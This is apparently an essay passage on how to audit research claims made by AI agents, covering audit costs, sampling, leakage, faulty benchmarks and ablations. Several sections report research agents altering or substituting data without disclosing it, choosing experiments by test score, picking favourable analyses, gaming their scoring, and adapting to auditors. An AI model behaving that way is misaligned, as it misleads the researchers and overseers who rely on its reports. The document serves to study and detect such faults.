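Producing a whole paper with an agent costs more. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), an agent took a paper through five rounds of AI review, revision and new experiments in about nine hours on one GPU. Each paper cost around $65, mostly in model fees, and the budget limited the study to 30 papers. The $575 comparison would still cost nearly nine times as much as one of these papers.

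An auditor can't check every claim the agents make unless it has a far larger budget than they do. Otherwise, it has to reject weak claims cheaply or leave some claims unaudited.

### Starting with the cheapest tests

A claim that fails an early test needs no further ones, so the order of the tests affects the total cost. If the tests catch different faults independently of one another, the auditor spends least by running them in order of

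cost of the test / share of claims it stops

starting with the lowest value. For example, a $5 check that stops 20% of claims costs $25 per claim stopped. It should come before a $30 check that stops 50%, which costs $60 per claim stopped.

Record checks usually come first, since they need little more than a language model. Tan (2026), in *AI-assisted Reviewing is Necessary and Should be Open*, promises a good AI review of a paper "for the cost of a coffee". An auditor can find some serious faults without any training runs. One of the ICML papers presented training only 0.77% of a model's parameters as a main advantage of its method, but counting the trained parameters in the released model gives 6.31%. However, an audit that stops at the record checks will miss real gains whose files are merely incomplete, so the agent should be free to resubmit those claims with better records.

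The 30-minute simple baseline comes next. It needs no graphics processor, and longer runs hardly improved it in Ellington and colleagues' tests. If it matches the new method, any claim that the task needs that method fails. For other claims, it can show what to check next, as when boosted trees beat the agent's untuned baseline in the invented example.

The auditor could then have tuned just the baseline on the original dataset. Twenty tuning trials, ten final runs of the tuned baseline, and ten runs of the new loss at the agent's own setting would take 20 GPU-hours and cost $40. If the new loss averaged 73.3%, as in the auditor's first rerun, its gain over the tuned baseline would be 0.6 points, clearly short of 1.25. The broad claim can't pass if the narrow one fails, so the auditor could have stopped there instead of spending $300.

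If the audit stops there, readers won't learn whether the new loss works on other datasets. The new loss also won't be retuned, which is unfair if the agent tried only a few settings. An auditor that wants to stop early should therefore give the new loss 20 trials of its own if the result is close.

### Making the full comparison cheaper

If a claim passes the cheap tests, the auditor still has to tune the compared methods equally, but it doesn't have to finish every trial. It can train all 20 settings for a quarter of the usual time and complete only the best five. Tuning then takes as much compute as 8.75 full runs instead of 20, and the cost of the $575 audit falls to $294. Some settings start slowly but finish well, so this shortcut is risky, especially for claims about optimizers, as Wen and colleagues' results showed. The auditor should check it against a few full-length trials of each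 method before relying on it.

Sharing baselines saves more when many claims concern the same task. Suppose 100 claims use the same network, the same five datasets and the same four baselines. The auditor tunes the baselines once, for 230 GPU-hours, and then needs 57.5 GPU-hours for each new method. The 100 audits cost $11,960 in total, compared with $57,500 if the auditor tunes the baselines again for each claim.

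But a mistake in a shared baseline would affect all 100 verdicts, much as weak copied scores distorted years of metric-learning papers. The auditor should rerun the shared baselines from time to time and retune them if a claim uses a different network or version of the data. It also needs a stricter acceptance rule, such as REUSE, because it judges so many methods on the same held-out data.

Faster code reduces the cost of every run. In 496 economics articles, Schwartz and colleagues' workflow made a calculation more than ten times as fast with similar or better accuracy. Training code that already uses a GPU well probably can't be sped up as much. Rewriting code can also introduce a bug, so the auditor should first confirm that the old and new versions give the same result on a short run.

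*ReproBridge* found that model fees were 17 to 24% lower when agents worked from a reorganised version of papers' files instead of the originals. This leaves out the cost of reorganising the files, but a research agent could avoid most of that cost by keeping its files in order as it works.

### Sampling, and claims that deserve a full audit

An auditor facing 1,000 claims could fully audit a random 50. At $575 each, this would cost $28,750 instead of $575,000. It would also show roughly how trustworthy the other claims are. If a share p of the n sampled claims fail, the 95% margin of error is about

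1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

so if 15 of the 50 fail, the failure rate is 30%, give or take 13 points. If none fail, the rate among all 1,000 is probably below 6%.

The disadvantage is that 950 claims get no full audit, so any illusory gains among them that survive the cheap checks will pass. Sampling can still discourage careless claims if a failure has consequences, such as an audit of everything else the agent submitted. If an agent submits ten illusory gains, the auditor has a 40% chance of sampling at least one. The auditor should draw the sample after the agents submit their claims, so that agents can't prepare only the sampled ones. It should also keep this sample separate from claims it audits because they look suspicious, because including those would inflate the estimated failure rate.

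Some claims are too important to leave to chance. A full audit is worthwhile if

chance that the gain is illusory × chance that the auditor catches it × cost of relying on it > cost of the audit

Suppose again that 30% of claims are illusory and that the auditor catches 90% of those. If ten teams would each spend $1,000 building on the claim, the expected saving is $2,700, well above $575. If one person would spend $500 trying it out, the expected saving is $135, and the cheap checks are enough. A more complete calculation would also subtract the cost of wrongly rejecting real gains.

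It is hard to predict how many people will build on a claim, but within an agent's own research loop it is often clear how much later work depends on one. Under the commit-or-discard rule, a false gain that the agent keeps can distort every later comparison. Ning and colleagues' agents kept 45 of 1,197 trials, and auditing those 45 at $575 each would cost about $26,000. A single audit comparing the final recipe with the starting one would cost far less and would show whether the agents had made progress overall, though not which changes were responsible. A sensible compromise is to audit the whole recipe first, then test individual changes before anyone copies them elsewhere.

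### Who might pay

Volunteers can check only a small part of the literature. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), an annual event for researchers who re-examine published work, accepted 16 papers this year.

Platforms and publishers can pay for more audits. Hugging Face (2026) allocated all 750 of its $20 computing credits within two days of starting its ICML challenge, and it offered another $4,000 in prizes. The total was $19,000 for logbooks on 2,226 papers, or less than $9 per paper, but participants presumably paid most of the model fees themselves, and many of their experiments were much smaller than the originals. Some economics and political science journals already run their own checks before publication.

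It is probably fairest for whoever runs an agent to pay for audits of its claims. The operator benefits if a claim passes, and a fee that grows with the claim's scope would discourage operators from submitting hundreds of broad claims that cost almost nothing to make. But a $92,000 audit would shut out small research groups, so funders or companies that plan to use a result may have to pay for the largest audits. The operator also shouldn't choose the auditor, because the auditor might go easy on claims to win more business. Operators could pay into a common fund, and the conference or platform that publishes the claims could assign the auditors.

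## False gains that would still pass

Even an audit with an unlimited budget would pass some false gains. Tuning the baselines, adding simple ones and testing on more datasets all rely on comparing methods with each other, and a comparison can't reveal a fault that affects every method in it. It also can't show why a method won or whether it would win under untested conditions.

### Leakage that every method shares

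Leakage lets a model learn from information that it wouldn't have when making real predictions. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) compiles reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 scientific fields. Sometimes the same example appears in both the training and the test data. In other cases an input reveals the answer, as when one study used blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure.

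Kapoor and Narayanan also re-analysed 12 papers on predicting civil wars. Four claimed that complex models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical model, and those same four had leakage. After correction, the complex models were no better in three of them. In the fourth, their lead fell from 0.14 to 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

All four papers already included a simple baseline. It had the same leaky data, but the complex models exploited the leak more, so the leak widened the gap between them. The same thing could explain the 0.7-point gain that remains in the invented example. Suppose that 5% of the test examples are copies of training examples, and that the new loss is 10 points better than the standard loss on those copies because it memorises more. If d is the share of copies, then

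measured gain = (1 − d) × gain on new examples + d × gain on copies

With these numbers, the gain on new examples is (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.95, or about 0.2 points. Retraining with new seeds wouldn't reveal this, and neither would testing on held-out data from the same source, because that data contains copies too.

The extra check is to inspect the data and the code that prepares it. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote 21 questions that researchers answer to justify that the training and test data never mix, that every input is legitimate, and that the test examples represent the cases the claim is about. They found that the questions would have exposed the leaks in all four papers, though they already knew where the leaks were. An auditor can search for copies automatically, but judging whether an input is legitimate requires knowledge of the subject.

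### Faulty benchmarks

A benchmark can also score answers wrongly. One task in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis problems, required a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for molecules, but the scoring script checked for ordinary drug names. A method that ignored the instructions could therefore beat one that followed them, and a rerun would reproduce that advantage.

Several rounds of human review had missed this fault. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, found it with BenchGuard, which uses a language model to compare each task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and software environment. The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 faults. Experts had separately reviewed 50 biology tasks from another benchmark and revised 17 of them to fix 24 problems. When BenchGuard audited the same tasks, the best single model found 13 of those problems,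 and five models together found 20. The five-model audit cost less than $15 and produced 383 findings, including repeats, which took someone under an hour to sort through.

Such faults are common. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Bianchi and colleagues had an agent examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported a major fault in 25.7% of them, ranging from 13% in mathematics to 42% in safety and alignment. People checked 56 of these reports and fully confirmed 73%. If that rate held for all the reports, about 19% of the tasks would have a major fault, but those 56 came from only 12 prominent benchmarks.

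Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work. It also changed some models' rankings. An auditor can therefore report each gain with and without the suspect tasks, as long as it flags them before checking which method benefits.

### A metric that measures something else

Scoring a trivial predictor exposes a metric that gives a useless model a high score, but not one that rewards a real ability other than the one claimed.

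Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics language model. In one experiment they rewarded every response that put an answer in the required box, even if the answer was wrong. The model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, rose by 13.8 points. An agent that reported this as better mathematical reasoning would give the correct score but probably misidentify what had improved, since the training rewarded only the format.

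Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that this model scored considerably lower when prompted in its developer's official chat format. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the score back to what the model could reach without that format before reinforcement learning.

No automatic check can guarantee that a metric measures the right thing, so the auditor should write down which ability the metric is meant to measure, then read a sample of the answers that only one method got right. The auditor can also rescore the answers with a grader that accepts any format.

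### Real gains with the wrong explanation

Shao and colleagues trained the same model with several other rewards, keeping the rest of the procedure the same.

| What the training rewarded | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 points |
| Responses chosen at random | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

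Suppose an agent invents a new reward, gains 25 points and credits the reward. The gain would appear again in a rerun, and probably on a second mathematics benchmark too, because Shao and colleagues saw a similar pattern on AMC, a set of competition problems. But random rewards alone give 21.4 points, so the agent could credit at most about 4 points to the content of its reward. Even rewarding correct answers gained only 7.7 points more than random rewards did.

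An ablation catches this. The auditor removes or replaces one part of a method and measures the gain again. Replacing the reward with a random one, for example, works like a placebo in a drug trial. In the invented example, the new loss might combine a new formula with label smoothing, a standard trick that makes training targets less certain. If the standard loss with label smoothing also scored 73.4%, the agent would have credited the wrong part. Testing that version takes another 30 runs, or $30 at the earlier prices. A method with several parts needs at least one such test for each.

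An ablation doesn't always settle why something works. In their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to the training algorithm's limit on how much each update can change the model. With random rewards, this limit can strengthen behaviors the model already has, such as writing out solutions as computer code, which rose from 65% of answers to over 90%. Before training, the model was right 60.9% of the time when it used code and 28.0% when it didn't.

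Wu and colleagues conclude that memorisation is the main cause. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, a model from another company. On a benchmark released later, the first model's rate was 0%. When they trained and tested it on newly generated long arithmetic problems, only correct rewards brought steady gains, but these problems also require different skills from MATH-500. *Checking the Checkers* describes a third explanation, based on the strength of the original model, and treats the question as open.

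The usual audit steps would have caught part of the problem. Chandak and colleagues' comparison suggested that the untrained model's score was too low, so tuning its prompt would have reduced the gain. Testing on problems newer than the model would also have helped, because on the 2025 AIME the four other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Testing on another family of models would have helped too, because Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from these rewards or got worse.

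### Choices that never reach the paper

Agents make many decisions that they don't report, and an auditor that starts from the finished claim may repeat those decisions. Luo and colleagues looked for four kinds of hidden fault in two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task that neither system's language model could have seen in training, which was to predict whether a secret rule accepts a row of coloured shapes.

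**Choosing easy datasets.** Each system had to pick 4 of 20 datasets without knowing how difficult they were. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, whatever their order. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly until it could see the best previous score on each dataset. It then picked from the easiest of five difficulty levels 47% of the time, up from 18%.

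**Leakage.** The researchers made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong, so an honest method could score only about 80% or 70%. They found no sign that The AI Scientist v2 or Agent Laboratory had trained on the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in 5 of 20 runs, scoring 100% in three of them, after using only part of the data or making up its own. Some of its papers didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory changed the data in 2 of 20 runs and didn't mention it in its papers.

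**Choosing a flattering metric.** The instructions named two equally suitable metrics, and the researchers arranged the test data so that one would look better. Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 systematically picked the better-looking metric, but their choices were arbitrary. When the instructions listed one particular metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs. When the order was reversed, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 used neither metric in 16 of 40 runs and substituted others.

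**Choosing by test score.** Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both let test scores influence which experiment they reported. Each system picked the best of five finished experiments. Researchers then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. The share of the time that Agent Laboratory chose that experiment fell from 78.5% to 43.5%, and for The AI Scientist v2 it fell from 82% to 31.5%. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results 49% of the time, which it had never done before.

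An audit with held-out data and its own list of datasets would catch most of these problems. If it only reran the agent's script, it would get the same 100% and miss the substituted data.

Luo and colleagues also tested how well Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly small language model, could detect the faults. They tested it on 200 projects for each kind of fault, half of them faulty. They had planted some of the faults, including leaks, by hand because the systems rarely or never produced them.

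| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Faults found with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Flattering metric | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Choice by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

Logs and code helped a lot, but the model still missed a third of the cases where test scores had guided the choice. It also flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten were faulty, 22% of its flags would be correct. Today's stronger models would probably do better.

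### Picking one analysis from many

A false gain can still pass if it comes from a choice that the auditor copies into its own protocol, such as which examples to exclude or which factors to adjust for. Retesting with new seeds and held-out data removes the luck from a score that was selected for being high, but the effect of the copied choice remains.

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same American health survey and asked one to show that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to show no link. Both had to use defensible methods, and both succeeded, with p-values of 0.0006 and 0.855. Rerunning either analysis would reproduce its result.

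The two results conflict less than the p-values suggest. The first agent found that the depression score was 0.045 points lower for every 10 units of vitamin D. The second agent's 95% interval, converted to the same scale, runs from 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher, so it includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent mainly found a less precise analysis, which it could present as evidence of no link.

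Agents sometimes select favorable results without being told to. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports that leading agents refused to select results in one setting but did so in up to 100% of their analyses in another. The paper proposes selective replay, a method that detects the selection and corrects the statistics for it. An auditor can also list the reasonable alternative analyses in advance and run them all. Three choices with two options each make eight analyses, and a gain that appears in only one of them deserves little trust.

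### Gains that disappear at a larger scale

An auditor with a limited budget tests small models, usually the same size as the agent's. A gain that exists only at that size will pass every step of the check. For example, the new optimizers' lead over AdamW shrank as models grew.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes agents that worked on training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. The measure was

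gap recovered = (trained strong model − weak teacher) / (strong model's full ability − weak teacher)

Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days by refining existing methods. Copies of Claude then recovered 97% in a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The strong model in these tests had only 4 billion parameters. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results then disappeared in production. Scale may not be the only reason, since production systems also differ from small experiments in other ways.

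The best check is to run the comparison at the model size people will use. If that takes too much compute, the auditor can measure the gain at several smaller sizes and look for a trend. In another invented example, the gain is 2.0 points with 10 million parameters, 1.4 with 100 million and 0.8 with 1 billion. If it keeps falling by 0.6 points with every tenfold increase, it will reach zero at about 20 billion. Three measurements are weak evidence for extrapolating that far, but they are enough to reject a claim that the gain doesn't depend on size. Without a larger test, the auditor should limit its verdict to the sizes it tested.

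### Baselines the auditor doesn't know

An auditor can only rerun the competing methods it has identified. In the recommendation study by Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, for example, an auditor that missed the 2011 linear model would have greatly overestimated the Mult-VAE network's lead.

The problem is worse if the agent has unknowingly reinvented an old method under a new name. *RIDAR* (2026), which describes a system for detecting misconduct by research agents, has a category for presenting existing work as original. To apply it, someone has to find the earlier work, which may belong to another field and use different words.

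A separate search agent could look for methods that solve the same problem, without seeing the original agent's list of baselines. The auditor could also publish its protocol and let anyone submit a baseline before the final verdict. Neither approach can prove that the list is complete, and nobody seems to have measured how often automated auditors miss the strongest baseline. It is also unknown whether training on research papers teaches language models to choose weak baselines.

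### Claims without a number

Agents also make claims that an auditor can't check just by rerunning an experiment, such as that a method is more elegant or that it works for a certain reason. *RIDAR* classes a claim that the records neither support nor contradict as "contribution inflation". An auditor can flag such a claim by reading, but the three experimental steps can't test it because there is no result to compare.

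The auditor can sometimes turn the claim into a prediction and test it. Shao and colleagues suspected that writing solutions as code made their model more accurate, so they used prompts and different rewards to make it write code more often. Its scores rose significantly each time, which supports the explanation but doesn't rule out others. If nobody can name a result that would count against a claim, the auditor should leave it out of the verdict and say so, because readers may otherwise assume that a pass on the numbers also covers the explanation.

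### Agents that adapt to the audit

So far the false gains have been accidents. If developers train agents on an auditor's verdicts, or keep only the agents that pass most often, they start to favor errors the auditor can't detect. This can happen without any agent intending to deceive, because agents that make such errors will look reliable while the others fail and are dropped.

The table shows what happens as illusory claims become harder for the auditor to catch, under the earlier assumption that 30% of 1,000 claims are illusory and that the auditor passes 90% of the real ones.

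| Illusory claims that pass | Illusory claims passed | Real claims passed | Illusory among all passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 630 | 4.5% |
| 50% | 150 | 630 | 19% |
| 90% | 270 | 630 | 30% |

In the last row, claims that pass are illusory as often as claims in general, so a pass is no evidence that a gain is real. The pass rate has also risen from 66% to 90%, which could look as if the agents had become more honest.

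No study has yet measured whether agents would game a full audit of machine-learning claims, and Luo and colleagues say they did not test it. But Anthropic reports that its automated researchers gamed their scoring in ways the developers had not anticipated. *Checking the Checkers* adds that a model must be able to find an error in a checker before it can exploit it. In one study, Llama-3.1-8B didn't start gaming its checker even after researchers primed it to, whereas Qwen models of a similar size did. An audit that works on today's agents could therefore fail on stronger ones.

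A false gain can still pass tests that use varied datasets and sealed answers if the whole pool of datasets has the same leak or the same poor metric. The auditor should draw the datasets from a large pool after the agent has submitted its claim, because an agent can't fit its method to data it can't predict. Keeping the answers out of the agent's reach prevents memorisation. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend shared benchmarks with secret test data, but warn that fields using them have sometimes concentrated on one accuracy score and neglected everything else that matters.

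The auditor can also keep a second, more thorough audit that nobody uses to train or select agents, and apply it to a random sample of the claims that passed. If more claims pass the ordinary audit over time while a larger share of the sample fails the thorough one, the agents have adapted to the ordinary audit, and the auditor has to change its checks. The auditor should report only the overall failure rate from the second audit, because detailed results would gradually turn it into another training signal.

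### What each step catches

In the table, "caught" means the step normally exposes the false gain when the auditor does it properly, and "partly" means it does so only in some cases. The ratings are judgments based on the cases in this and earlier sections.

| Kind of illusory gain | Record check | Rerun with equal tuning | Trivial and simple baselines | More datasets and fresh data | Extra check |
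|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported result | Caught | Partly | Missed | Missed | None needed |
| Lucky run or choice on test data | Partly | Caught | Missed | Caught | None needed |
| Unequal conditions or weak baseline | Partly | Caught | Partly | Missed | Second code base for the baseline |
| Flattering metric | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed | None needed |
| Needless complexity | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed | None needed |
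| Narrow gain | Partly | Missed | Missed | Caught | None needed |
| Leakage shared by all methods | Partly | Missed | Missed | Partly | Search for copies and question every input |
| Faulty benchmark | Missed | Missed | Missed | Partly | Audit the benchmark and rescore without suspect tasks |
| Metric that measures something else | Missed | Partly | Missed | Missed | Read sample answers and use a second metric |
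| Wrong cause | Missed | Partly | Partly | Partly | Ablations and placebo versions |
| One analysis picked from many | Partly | Missed | Missed | Partly | Run the reasonable alternatives |
| Gain only at small scale | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Test at several sizes or at full size |
| Strong baseline unknown to the auditor | Missed | Missed | Partly | Missed | Independent search and open submissions; no complete check known |
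| Claim without a number | Partly | Missed | Missed | Missed | Turn it into a prediction; otherwise none known |
| Gain adapted to the audit | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | A second audit kept out of training; no complete check known |
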